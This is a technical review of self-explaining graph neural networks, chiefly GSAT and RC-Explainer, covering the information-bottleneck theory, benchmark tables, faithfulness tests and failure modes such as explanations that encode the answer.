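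IB-subgraph selects nodes deterministically. An MLP gives each node a probability of belonging to the subgraph, and a connectivity loss pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1 and encourages the selected nodes to be neighbours. The same graph always produces the same subgraph. This changes what the information penalty does, as the following identity shows:

I(G_S; G) = H(G_S) − H(G_S | G)

The second term is the uncertainty about the subgraph once the input is known, which is zero for a deterministic method such as IB-subgraph. IB-subgraph can therefore reduce the mutual information only by lowering H(G_S), the variety of subgraphs it returns across the dataset. Miao and colleagues argue that this favours small subgraphs, since there are fewer of them. GSAT mainly increases the second term by adding noise, which does not directly penalise size.

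Yu and colleagues tested their method by comparing the chemical properties of whole molecules with those of the selected subgraphs. For the predicted probability of activity against a dopamine receptor, the average difference was 0.06, compared with 0.21 without the mutual information term and 0.16 for the better of two attention baselines. For a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1, the difference was 0.38, only slightly better than the best baseline's 0.41. The mutual information term helped, but by very different amounts for different properties.

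### Post-hoc explanation as a single projection

Miao and colleagues use the bottleneck objective to criticise post-hoc explainers in general. A post-hoc method first trains the predictor f with no information limit. It then freezes f and looks for the extractor that brings the combined system within the limit while losing the least information about the label. They call this a one-step projection onto the set of networks that respect the limit. Joint training can keep adjusting the predictor and extractor to each other, whereas the post-hoc method stops after one step.

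The trouble comes from the frozen model, which learned to classify complete molecules. It may give the nitro group alone a probability of only 0.6, even if that group fully determines the label, so the right explanation is penalised. Miao and colleagues cite GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs, where the training loss stayed high and the explanations were poor even though the base models classified almost every graph correctly. Optimising harder lowers the loss but risks the overfitting they observed in PGExplainer on Mutag. Since the projection starts from f, its end point depends on f, which would account for the wide spread of results between base models.

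This argument holds if the goal is to find the part of the data that determines the label, but it is weaker if the goal is to explain a particular model. A chemist who wants to know why a deployed network flagged a compound needs an explanation of that network, including any misleading patterns it relies on. Joint training produces a different network, which may flag the same compound for a different reason.

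GSAT can also start from a pre-trained model f. Miao and colleagues call this variant GSAT*. They copy the weights of f into the shared network, then continue training with the full GSAT loss. This changes the weights, so GSAT* explains the fine-tuned model, not the original f. They say it often gives better explanations than training from scratch, but with both types of network they tried, it did worse on BA-2Motifs and Mutag and better on the other four datasets, sometimes only slightly.

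### Explanation AUC

Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with three post-hoc explainers and two self-explaining networks, IB-subgraph and DIR. DIR repeatedly splits training graphs into parts and recombines them to find parts that predict the label whatever surrounds them. Miao and colleagues tested the methods on BA-2Motifs, Mutag and MNIST-75sp, in which each handwritten digit becomes a graph of image patches and the correct explanation is the patches that contain ink. All methods in the table use a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common design that adds up the messages from a node's neighbours. The figures are explanation AUC in percent.

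| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.35 ± 3.29 | 61.98 ± 5.45 | 59.01 ± 2.04 |
| PGExplainer | 84.59 ± 9.09 | 60.91 ± 17.10 | 69.34 ± 4.32 |
| GraphMask | 92.54 ± 8.07 | 62.23 ± 9.01 | 73.10 ± 6.41 |
| IB-subgraph | 86.06 ± 28.37 | 91.04 ± 6.59 | 51.20 ± 5.12 |
| DIR | 82.78 ± 10.97 | 64.44 ± 28.81 | 32.35 ± 9.39 |
| GSAT | 98.74 ± 0.55 | 99.60 ± 0.51 | 83.36 ± 1.02 |
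| GSAT* | 97.43 ± 1.77 | 97.75 ± 0.92 | 83.70 ± 1.46 |

GSAT beats the best baseline by 6 points on BA-2Motifs, 9 on Mutag and 10 on MNIST-75sp. It is also more consistent: its results varied by about one point or less between runs, while those of the best baselines varied by 6 to 8. IB-subgraph's spread of 28 points on BA-2Motifs suggests that some runs failed completely. Because Mutag has so few edges to find, a method can get a high AUC there and still make mistakes at the top of the ranking, but few such mistakes are possible at GSAT's 99.6%.

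Some details of the comparison favour GSAT. Miao and colleagues scored the self-explaining networks at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, but scored the post-hoc explainers at their last epoch, when the performance of PGExplainer and GraphMask may already have declined. IB-subgraph was so slow that they ran it with five random seeds instead of ten, and they could barely tune it. But GSAT also beats the higher results originally published for PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs and Mutag.

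GSAT trained from scratch had no clear lead on Spurious-Motif, a harder synthetic dataset with three classes, each defined by a motif attached to a larger base graph. In the training data, each motif appears with one particular type of base with probability b, so the base also helps predict the label. At b = 0.7, GSAT scored 74.07%, behind DIR at 77.68%. At b = 0.9, it scored 71.97%, behind PGExplainer at 72.34%. GSAT* did much better, scoring 85.56% at b = 0.7 and 83.59% at b = 0.9.

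More recent results suggest that BA-2Motifs no longer separates good methods from mediocre ones. When Tai and colleagues reran GSAT with a GIN, it scored 99.30%, but plain attention with no penalty scored 99.31% and a network with a size penalty scored 99.32%. GSAT led on three molecular datasets, by about 1 point on 3MR and Mutagenicity and by 6 points on Benzene, where it scored 90.66% and the size-penalised network scored 84.38%. According to Tai and colleagues, the encoders of such networks learn from randomly sampled subgraphs, so their comparison tests the choice of penalty more than the effect of the noise.

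### Removing the noise and the KL term

Miao and colleagues tested the parts of GSAT separately on Spurious-Motif. To remove the noise, they used the keep probability itself as the edge weight. To remove the KL term, they set β to 0. The results below are explanation AUCs, in percent, with a GIN.

| Version | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 79.81 ± 3.98 | 74.07 ± 5.28 | 71.97 ± 4.41 |
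| Noise without the KL term | 66.00 ± 11.04 | 65.92 ± 3.28 | 66.31 ± 6.82 |
| KL term without noise | 59.64 ± 5.33 | 55.78 ± 2.84 | 55.27 ± 7.49 |
| Neither | 63.37 ± 12.33 | 60.61 ± 10.08 | 66.19 ± 7.76 |

Without noise, the KL term does more harm than good. This makes sense because a fixed weight of 0.7 only weakens the message, and later layers can scale it back up. The penalty pulls all the weights towards the same value without blocking any information, so important edges stand out less in the ranking. With noise, a keep probability of 0.7 means the edge is often weak or missing, so the network has to raise the probability of the edges it relies on.

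The size of these effects depends on the network. Miao and colleagues repeated the test with principal neighbourhood aggregation (PNA), which pools messages in several ways at once. Removing only the noise lowered AUC by 17 to 20 points with the GIN but by 4 to 11 with PNA. At b = 0.5, removing only the KL term lowered PNA's AUC from 83.34% to 82.01%, a drop well within the spread between runs.

They also replaced the KL term with an l1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the edge weights and so pushes all of them towards 0. Even with its strength tuned between 0.00001 and 1, the l1 penalty gave consistently worse explanations than the KL term. A likely reason is that an edge whose weight falls near 0 early in training contributes almost nothing afterwards, so training has little chance to raise its weight again if it is useful. An edge with a weight of 0.7 is still sampled often. In the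 2026 rerun, GSAT and the size-penalised network nearly tied on most of the datasets, which suggests that this advantage matters mainly on difficult data.

### Later changes to the noise and the prior

Several later methods keep the bottleneck but add the noise elsewhere. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) describes Learnable Randomness Injection, a 2023 method that uses a Gaussian prior as well as the Bernoulli one. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023) adds noise to the node vectors instead of the edges, with more noise for unimportant nodes.

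Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, object to the fractional edge weights. In theory, the prediction should be an average over many sampled subgraphs. GSAT and similar networks instead make one prediction from a single graph with weighted edges, the same shortcut GNNExplainer uses. The weighted-graph prediction and the average differ even in a two-layer linear network. If an edge has a keep probability of 0.5, a message that crosses it and comes back returns at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of its strength on the weighted graph. Across sampled graphs, it returns at full strength half the time, for an average of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' method, Graph Multilinear neT (GMT), draws random subgraphs and averages the predictions, then trains a new classifier using the finished edge scorer. They report gains of up to 10% in explanation quality and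 accuracy over earlier methods.

The prior has changed less. *ST-TGExplainer* (2026) extends the approach to graphs that change over time and still uses an independent coin flip for each edge, with the same fixed r for all edges. *BetaExplainer* (2024), a post-hoc method, places a Beta distribution on the edge mask. This is a flexible distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, so the method can represent both an edge's importance and the uncertainty about it.

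Other work deals with the irrelevant edges that GSAT leaves with middling scores. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that weak penalties leave redundant edges in explanations, which makes the explanations differ between random seeds. They combine the explanations of several separately trained networks, which requires about 400% more computation with five networks. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead run the trained network a second time on its own masked graph and lower any edge score that changes. This requires only 4–6% more computation, and it raised GSAT's explanation AUC on Benzene from 90.66% to 92.17%, with smaller gains elsewhere.

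*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also feeds the masked graph back into the network, but multiplies the new scores by the old ones. If the network gives an edge the same score each time, a score of 0.7 drops to 0.49 after one repeat and 0.34 after two, while a score of 0.99 stays above 0.97. With a GIN on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, this raised GSAT's explanation AUC from 71.97% to 80.49% without further training.

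Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned the network with a new loss that drops the KL term and rewards masks that agree from one pass to the next. The fine-tuned GIN reached AUCs of 84.41%, 84.00% and 80.07% at b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The case for replacing the KL term is weak, because fine-tuning with GSAT's original loss gave a higher AUC at b = 0.9 with the GIN, and at all three values of b with PNA. They also compare their results only with GSAT trained from scratch, although GSAT*, from the original 2022 paper, had already reached 85.55%, 85.56% and 83.59% with a GIN.

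## Whether GSAT finds the cause of a label and reports what the network uses

GSAT usually ranks the edges of a known motif highly. Miao and colleagues also argue that its information bottleneck identifies the part of a graph that determines the label, even when other parts happen to correlate with the label in the training data. If so, a chemist could treat the highlighted atoms as a hypothesis about why compounds are mutagenic. But a network could highlight the right atoms and still base its prediction on others, so its explanations also need testing against its own behaviour.

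### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.1 in the GSAT paper assumes that every graph G contains a motif G*, and that the label is

Y = h(G*) + ε

where h is an invertible function and ε is noise independent of G. It states that for any β from 0 to 1, choosing G_S = G* maximises the bottleneck objective, I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G).

The proof relies on conditional mutual information. I(a; b | c) is the information that a and b share beyond what c already provides. Because G_S comes from G and has no other source of information about the label, the chain rule for mutual information gives

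I(G_S; Y) = I(G; Y) − I(G; Y | G_S)

I(G_S; G) = I(G; Y) + I(G; G_S | Y) − I(G; Y | G_S)

Substituting both into the objective turns it into

(1 − β) I(G; Y) − (1 − β) I(G; Y | G_S) − β I(G; G_S | Y)

The choice of subgraph has no effect on I(G; Y). The term I(G; Y | G_S) is missed information, which is what the full graph could still add about the label. The term I(G; G_S | Y) is surplus information, which is what the subgraph reveals about the graph beyond its label. Neither can be negative, so a subgraph with no missed and no surplus information must be optimal. The motif has no missed information, because it leaves only the noise unexplained and G holds no information about the noise. Miao and colleagues say it has no surplus information either, because inverting h recovers the motif from the label as G* = h⁻¹(Y − ε).

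The claim about surplus holds only if the label alone reveals the motif, which noise can prevent. Suppose two motifs are equally common, one per class, and random errors flip 10% of the labels (noise added modulo 2). The motif carries 0.53 bits about the recorded label and 1 bit about the graph, so its score is 0.53 − β. An empty subgraph scores 0, which is higher than the motif's score once β exceeds 0.53, although the theorem is supposed to cover every β up to 1.

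Even without noise, the proof shows only that the motif is one of the best choices. The full graph ties with it at β = 0, and the empty subgraph ties with it at β = 1.

### A class with two motifs

For h to be invertible, each label must correspond to exactly one motif, which is rarely the case in chemistry. For example, Mutag's ground-truth explanations include two groups, NO2 and NH2, for the same label.

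In a noiseless dataset with two equally common classes, each with two equally likely motifs, the label carries 1 bit of information, but identifying one of the four motifs takes 2 bits. The true motif therefore scores 1 − 2β. This is β bits below the highest possible score, 1 − β, because the motif also reveals which of its class's two motifs is present.

Now suppose each graph also has one of two backgrounds, which matches the label 90% of the time but has no influence on it. The background carries 0.53 bits about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so it scores 0.53 − β, which is about 0.47 bits below the maximum for any β. When β exceeds 0.47, the background scores higher than the true motif.

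GSAT's usual β is much smaller than this, about 0.03 in a graph with 30 edges. At that value, the motif scores 0.93 and the background 0.50. GSAT also minimises a different loss, whose penalty depends on how many edges the network keeps rather than how rare the motif is. At r = 0.7 in a 30-edge graph, keeping all six edges of a house motif with probability 1 adds 0.07 nats to this loss, while predicting from a background that is wrong 10% of the time adds 0.33 nats. The best solution to GSAT's loss therefore still uses the motif in this example. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but experiments are needed to tell whether training finds the motif in practice.

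### Accuracy when the background misleads

Each graph in Spurious-Motif combines a motif (a cycle, house or crane) with a base (a tree, ladder or wheel). The dataset suits this question because the motif alone determines the label, but in the training data each motif appears with a partner base with probability b. The other two bases are equally likely, so the base is uninformative at b = 1/3. At b = 0.9, a network that uses only the base would classify 90% of the training graphs correctly, but only a third of the test graphs, which pair motifs and bases at random.

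Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with methods for learning patterns that hold across different conditions. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment, and V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments. The figures below are test accuracies in percent, using the same type of network as the DIR paper.

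| Method | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.69 ± 1.73 | 38.93 ± 1.74 | 33.61 ± 1.02 |
| V-REx | 39.43 ± 2.69 | 39.08 ± 1.56 | 34.81 ± 2.04 |
| IRM | 41.30 ± 1.28 | 40.16 ± 1.74 | 35.12 ± 2.71 |
| DIR | 45.50 ± 2.15 | 43.36 ± 1.64 | 39.87 ± 0.56 |
| GSAT | 53.27 ± 5.12 | 56.50 ± 3.96 | 53.11 ± 4.64 |
| GSAT* | 43.27 ± 4.58 | 42.51 ± 5.32 | 45.76 ± 5.32 |

GSAT has a clear lead, and at b = 0.9 it is 13 points ahead of DIR. But it still misclassifies nearly half the test graphs, even though the data have one motif per class, have no label noise, and satisfy the theorem's premise. Its explanations are also less precise than one would expect from their AUC. At b = 0.9, about two of its five top-ranked edges belong to the motif, compared with about one for DIR.

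The advantage depends on the network. Plain PNA reaches 66.35% at b = 0.7 and 61.40% at b = 0.9, and adding GSAT lowers these to 64.38% and 57.01%. When Chen and colleagues, who developed GMT, reran PNA with GSAT, they got 67.78% and 51.51%. The loss at b = 0.7 may therefore be due to chance, but at b = 0.9 there was a loss in both experiments.

The KL term, which is meant to keep irrelevant information out, has mixed effects too. With a GIN, removing it from GSAT raised accuracy at b = 0.9 from 44.22% to 49.84%, about one standard deviation, but lowered accuracy by 6 points at b = 0.5. With PNA, removing it lowered accuracy at every b. The noise helps more consistently. At b = 0.9, removing only the noise cut accuracy to 37.98% with the GIN and 39.56% with PNA.

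GSAT*, the version that fine-tunes an existing network, gave the most awkward result. With a GIN at b = 0.7, it was much better than GSAT at ranking the motif's edges, but its accuracy was only 41.26%, against 49.12% for GSAT and 39.04% for a plain GIN. Perhaps its classifier could not tell the motifs apart, or perhaps the base still influenced it, but explanation AUC can't show which.

### What fidelity means without a fixed model

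For a post-hoc explainer, fidelity means faithfulness to the fixed base model f. Explanations from GSAT and GSAT* can be faithful only to the networks those methods train.

Fidelity within such a network includes both sufficiency and necessity. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation does. A proper test must rerun the extractor, which scores the edges, on each altered graph. The extractor takes the whole graph as input, so changing an edge it did not highlight may change which edges it highlights.

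Although GSAT is a self-explaining network, it is not guaranteed to pass the sufficiency test, because its classifier receives the irrelevant edges as well as the ones the extractor selects.

### Information from outside the explanation

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several self-explaining networks and found problems with both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. According to the summary in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025), popular networks in these tests seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

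To find out why, Azzolin and colleagues identified four ways for the rest of the graph to influence the prediction:

- The extractor gives irrelevant edges low scores instead of exact zeros, so messages still cross them.
- The final readout merges the vectors of all nodes, including those outside the explanation.
- The classifier receives node vectors that the extractor has already computed from the whole graph, instead of the raw node features.
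- Some layers exchange information between distant nodes, whatever the edge scores.

GSAT gives its classifier the raw features, but it has the problems with low scores and the readout. Some versions also have layers that connect distant nodes. Azzolin and colleagues measured GSAT's faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, on a scale from 0 to 100. On Motif2, a synthetic motif dataset, GSAT classified 92% of graphs correctly and scored 61 for faithfulness. On BaMS, another synthetic dataset, it classified 100% correctly but scored only 35. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules, it classified 79% correctly and scored 27.

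Restricting the readout to the explanation raised faithfulness slightly, from 61 to 63 on Motif2 and from 27 to 33 on BBBP, with no loss of accuracy. Forcing the scores to exact zeros did much worse, reducing accuracy on Motif2 to 53% and faithfulness to 24. Exact zeros stop the most obvious leak, but they also block the gradients that training needs.

These faithfulness scores depend on how one alters the graph, so they mean little without a description of the alterations. In a comparison of three networks on Motif2, GSAT had the second-highest sufficiency (78) when the alterations included replacing the rest of the graph with parts of another graph, and the highest (84) when the only alteration was deleting random edges.

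Azzolin and colleagues also prove that, unless the explanation is strictly sufficient, some change to the background can alter the prediction even if the extractor always returns exactly the motif. This fits the results for GSAT* on Spurious-Motif. Across three networks and three synthetic datasets, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar graphs was smaller where explanations were both more faithful and closer to the true motif, with a correlation of −0.83.

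A post-hoc explainer would not necessarily do better. Azzolin and colleagues show that if an ordinary network never gives two different graphs the same internal representation, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph-level prediction is the entire graph. Any smaller explanation of such a network can be at most approximately faithful.

The objection that Chen and colleagues raise to fractional edge weights bears on faithfulness too. If α_e is the keep probability of edge e, and c is the classifier, the average prediction over sampled subgraphs is

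F(α; G) = Σ c(G_S) × Π α_e × Π (1 − α_e)

The sum runs over all subgraphs G_S, and each term has a factor α_e for each edge the subgraph keeps and 1 − α_e for each edge it drops. This average is called the subgraph multilinear extension. GSAT's single prediction can differ from it, so the keep probabilities may not reflect how much each edge contributes.

To measure the consequences, they replaced the learned edge scores with random ones of the same mean and spread, and recorded how far the prediction moved. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's prediction moved only a third to a half as far as a prediction averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. A prediction that barely changes when the scores are randomized can't depend much on which edges the explanation highlights. But some insensitivity is harmless when a graph contains duplicate evidence, such as two nitro groups.

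GMT improved on GSAT's explanations and accuracy in experiments. With PNA on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, GMT had an explanation AUC of 85.26% and an accuracy of 67.90%, compared with 80.70% and 51.51% for GSAT. The accuracy gain depends on GMT's retrained classifier. Without it, GMT's accuracy was 52.98%.

### The smallest subgraph that keeps the label

Better training would bring a network closer to the minimum of its loss. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) works out what the explanations look like at that minimum for GSAT and several similar networks. The analysis assumes perfect accuracy, a classifier that is also right on complete graphs, and an extractor that gives edges only two possible scores. For GSAT, these are 1 for edges in the explanation and r for all others.

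With the prediction loss already at its minimum, only the KL penalty can vary. Each edge at 1 adds the same penalty, so the total loss depends only on how many edges the explanation contains. The best explanation is therefore the smallest subgraph that gives the right label, which Azzolin and colleagues call a trivial explanation. Under these assumptions GSAT favors small subgraphs, although Miao and colleagues present it as having no such preference.

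The smallest sufficient subgraph is a good explanation for tasks that depend on whether a motif is present. If the label is positive whenever a graph contains a particular star, the smallest sufficient subgraph is the star, and adding back other parts of the graph cannot change the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for any positive label that requires only that some pattern exist.

Other rules give much less informative explanations. For example, one classifier might accept any graph with at least one edge, while another accepts a graph only if every node has an edge. For every graph that both accept, the smallest sufficient subgraph is a single edge, so the explanations do not distinguish the two classifiers. The second classifier rejects a graph of three nodes with only two joined, because the third node is isolated. A user would expect the explanation to highlight that node, but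 the classifier also rejects any one of the three nodes taken alone, so each is an equally good trivial explanation.

A trivial explanation can also have no necessity. If a graph has ten edges and the rule requires only one, removing the highlighted edge leaves nine others, so the label stays the same. The two nitro groups raise the same difficulty, because a minimal explanation gives only one sufficient reason and would have to cover every alternative to be necessary.

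Azzolin and colleagues respond with a two-channel network, in which a self-explaining graph network handles structure and a simpler model with readable rules handles properties such as counts of node types. On three synthetic and five real datasets, it performed as well as or better than common self-explaining networks. The design helps when a short rule exists, but the graph channel still produces trivial explanations.

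### Explanations that encode the answer

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure, in which the explanation is unrelated to how the network reached its answer. Its example is a dataset called RBGV, in which each graph contains red and blue nodes and its label is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label.

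An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. In effect, the extractor does the classification and encodes the result in its choice of node, so the classifier only has to learn that violet means positive and green means negative. The network's predictions are always correct, but its explanations never include a red or blue node.

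Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT and four other networks can reach the lowest possible loss this way if the extractor's scores take only two values and every graph contains a suitable set of nodes, one per class. In molecules, carbon and hydrogen atoms would nearly meet the second condition.

The bottleneck objective behind Theorem 4.1 does not rule out such codes. The highlighted node encodes only the label, so it has no missed information and no surplus. Where each class has one motif, the code and the true motif score equally well. In the example with two motifs per class, the code scores better by β bits. GSAT's practical loss can also be lower for the code, since marking one node incurs a smaller penalty than marking a whole motif.

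To show that training can produce such networks, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT to highlight planted explanations: green and violet nodes in RBGV, background pixels in images of digits (MNISTsp), and punctuation in movie-review sentences (SST2P). They also trained GSAT normally, with settings that encourage small explanations. They checked both versions with a new measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph, and rejects the explanation if any of these graphs gets a different prediction. All figures are percentages for GSAT, and the match with the planted explanation is an F1 score.

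| Dataset | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, planted | Match with planted explanation | EST rejections, planted | EST rejections, normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 49 | 59.3 |
| MNISTsp | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 100 | 2.4 |
| MUTAG | 80.6 | 79.6 | 95.0 | 94 | 64.5 |
| SST2P | 84.0 | 82.6 | 97.2 | 62 | 0.0 |

Planting false explanations reduced GSAT's accuracy by less than 1.5 points on every dataset. A company could therefore supply an accurate network whose explanations hide its use of a protected attribute. The company would need to control training, as one that sells predictions as a service would.

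Normally trained networks gave mixed results. On MNISTsp, GSAT highlighted the digits and EST rejected few of its explanations. On MUTAG, it highlighted single atoms that carry little information about the label, and EST rejected nearly two thirds of its explanations. The high rejection rate on RBGV is harder to interpret, because the label depends on a count and no small set of nodes could be sufficient. SMGNN, another self-explaining network, is a clearer example of the failure. It classified 86.8% of the MNISTsp digits correctly while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations.

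### Detecting and preventing the failure

Common fidelity scores often fail to detect these codes. Suppose the explanation of a negative RBGV graph is the green node. When the network runs on that node alone, the input has no red or blue nodes, so the extractor highlights green again and the prediction stays negative. The keep score therefore looks perfect. For the planted GSAT explanations on RBGV, the keep score led to rejection in 12% of cases and the remove score in 15%. On MUTAG, the remove score led to rejection in only 5%.

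EST did better because it tries many combinations of the missing parts, but with 50 attempts per graph it still accepted about half the planted explanations on RBGV. EST can also reject a faithful explanation when a partly rebuilt graph gets a different prediction only because it looks unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider approving a misleading explanation worse.

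EST cannot detect padding either. Its rejection rate on SST2P was zero even though GSAT returned the entire graph. Such an output is an extreme case of the redundancy that Tai and colleagues blamed for explanations that vary between random seeds. Stronger pressure towards small explanations would reduce the padding, but it would also favour a one-node code.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, propose training for faithfulness directly. They link it to self-consistency, which means that a network should give the same explanation when run again on its own explanation. In the RBGV example, a self-consistency check would expose half of the code, because the extractor, given only the violet node, finds no blue majority and switches to green. But the extractor could pass the check by also learning to highlight whatever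 it receives when there are no red or blue nodes. Exposing that version requires putting some of the red and blue nodes back, as EST does.

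## RC-Explainer: building the subgraph one edge at a time

Reinforced Causal Explainer (RC-Explainer) starts from an empty subgraph and adds one edge at a time, taking into account the edges it has already chosen. Like PGExplainer, it is trained post-hoc on many graphs while the base model f stays fixed. But PGExplainer and GSAT compute a separate keep probability for every edge and return the highest-ranked edges. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that these edges are often redundant and that the ranking misses edges that matter mainly in combination.

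### The case against separate edge scores

Wang and colleagues give the example of a molecule that f classifies as mutagenic. A gradient-based explainer ranks a nitrogen–carbon bond (N–C) first. When f receives only that bond, it gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.31, and adding a double bond between two carbons (C=C) raises this to only 0.35. One nitrogen–oxygen bond (N=O) from a nitro group gives 0.72, and two N=O bonds together give 0.95. The researchers think the N–C bond ranks high because it often sits next to a nitro group.

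An edge's value therefore depends on which other edges are in the subgraph. Two edges that carry the same information can both score high, although the second adds nothing once the first is included.

This objection applies more to the final ranking than to the training. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer run f on the whole masked graph, so the gradient for one edge depends on the weights of all the others. But neither method can make the choice of one edge depend on the choice of another. PGExplainer therefore could not represent an explanation that consists of one nitro group or the other. A sequential method can, by picking any of the four N=O bonds first and then almost always picking the other bond in the same nitro group.

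### Greedy causal screening

Ideally, an explainer would compare every subgraph of K edges, but a molecule with 30 bonds already has 4,060 subsets of three. Causal screening is a cheaper search. At each step, it tries every unused edge e, runs f on the current subgraph with and without e, and keeps the edge with the largest effect:

A(e | G_{k−1}) = p(y | G) × ln[p(y | G_{k−1} ∪ {e}) / p(y | G_{k−1})]

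Here y is the label f predicted for the full graph G, and G_{k−1} is the subgraph after k − 1 steps. The effect is positive if the new edge raises the probability of y and negative if it lowers it. Choosing three of 30 bonds by trying every remaining bond at each step takes 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 trials. Choosing 60 of the 595 edges in a social network takes 33,930.

Wang and colleagues point out that, besides the computation it requires, this search explains each instance separately. A greedy search can also miss the combinations of edges that motivated it. Suppose f gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.10 on an empty graph and on either of two bonds alone, but 0.95 on both together. Neither bond changes the probability by itself, so the search has no basis for picking either one first.

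### States, actions and the policy network

RC-Explainer replaces the exhaustive trials with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Each graph is a separate environment. The state is the subgraph built so far, which is empty at the start. Each action adds one unused edge to the subgraph, and the agent then receives a reward for that step.

A policy network computes the probability of each action. A graph neural network g, separate from f, runs on the full graph and produces a vector for every node. For each unused edge, an MLP combines the vectors of its two end nodes, along with any features of the edge itself, into an edge vector. The policy network also pools the vectors of the nodes already in the subgraph into a subgraph vector. A second MLP turns each edge vector and the subgraph vector into a score, and a softmax converts the scores of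 all the unused edges into probabilities.

The subgraph vector lets earlier choices influence later ones. After the agent picks one N=O bond, the score of a remaining C–H or N=O bond can change.

The last layer of the second MLP has separate weights for each class and uses the set for the class that f predicts. The weights for "mutagenic" are therefore trained only on molecules that f classifies as mutagenic, while the rest of the policy network is trained on all molecules.

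### The reward

The reward for adding an edge is its causal effect A, plus 1 if f assigns the label y to the new subgraph and minus 1 if it does not. Taking p(y | G) as 1, the example molecule gives these rewards:

| Step | Probability of "mutagenic" | Causal term | Label term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second N=O bond to the first | 0.72 → 0.95 | ln(0.95/0.72) = 0.28 | +1 | 1.28 |
| Add C=C to N–C | 0.31 → 0.35 | ln(0.35/0.31) = 0.12 | −1 | −0.88 |

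The rewards differ by 2.16, of which the label term contributes 2 and the causal term 0.16. The causal difference is small partly because the logarithm measures relative change. The second N=O bond raises the probability almost six times as much as the C=C bond does, but its causal term is only 2.3 times as large.

The label term can also make the reward positive for a bond that lowers the probability. For example, a bond that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.60 has a causal term of −0.46, but its reward is +0.54 because f keeps the label.

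With two classes, if only one of two candidate edges gives the right label, both terms are higher for that edge. With five classes, the terms can conflict. One edge might raise the probability of the right class to 0.45 while another class reaches 0.50, and a second edge might raise it to only 0.30 but leave every other class below that. The causal term is then 0.41 higher for the first edge, but the label term is 2 higher for the second.

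Over a whole sequence, the causal terms telescope, meaning that the intermediate probabilities cancel. Writing p_k for the probability of y after k steps,

ln(p_1/p_0) + ln(p_2/p_1) + … + ln(p_K/p_{K−1}) = ln(p_K/p_0)

Suppose the predicted probability for the empty graph, p_0, is 0.40. Adding the two N=O bonds in the order above gives causal terms that sum to 0.59 + 0.28 = 0.87. If the other bond alone gives a probability of 0.60, starting with it gives 0.41 + 0.46 = 0.87. The sum depends only on the final subgraph, because p_0 is the same for every sequence. It equals a constant minus the cross-entropy loss on that subgraph, so it is the same attribution objective that GNNExplainer uses, applied to whole edges instead of fractional ones.

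The label terms do depend on the order in which edges are added. Over four steps, they add up to +4 if the subgraph gives the right label from the first edge onwards, but to −2 if it gives the right label only after the last edge. The total reward therefore favours putting the decisive edges first, which suits a user who looks only at the top of the ranking.

### Training with REINFORCE

Picking an edge is a discrete choice, so gradients can't flow from f's output back through it to the policy network. PGExplainer gets round this with fractional edge weights. RC-Explainer uses REINFORCE, a method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely:

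maximise over φ: average of R(G_{k−1}, e_k) × log P_φ(e_k | G_{k−1}, y)

R is the reward, P_φ is the policy network's probability for the chosen edge, and the average runs over steps and training graphs. Suppose the policy picks a bond that had a probability of 0.2 and the reward is 1.28. The gradient for that bond's score is 1.28 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.02, and for another candidate bond with a probability of 0.3 it is −1.28 × 0.3 = −0.38. A positive reward therefore makes the chosen bond more likely and the other candidates less likely, while a negative reward does the opposite.

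If adding any of the candidate edges keeps the right label, they all receive the same +1. This doesn't change the average update, because softmax probabilities can't all rise at once, but it makes individual updates noisier.

REINFORCE has two practical advantages. The model f receives subgraphs whose edges are fully present or absent, and training needs only f's output probabilities. PGExplainer also needs f's internal node vectors and gradients, which the owner of a commercial model might not share.

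The objective as printed weights each choice only by its immediate reward. If two bonds support the prediction only as a pair, the first gets no credit for making the second useful, so the agent has the same weakness as greedy search. Counting later rewards too would fix this, because the telescoping sum would then credit the first bond with the final probability. The objective also doesn't reward variety. The policy could alternate between two equally good nitro groups, but training may settle on one. GFlowExplainer, by contrast, is designed to sample subgraphs in proportion to their reward.

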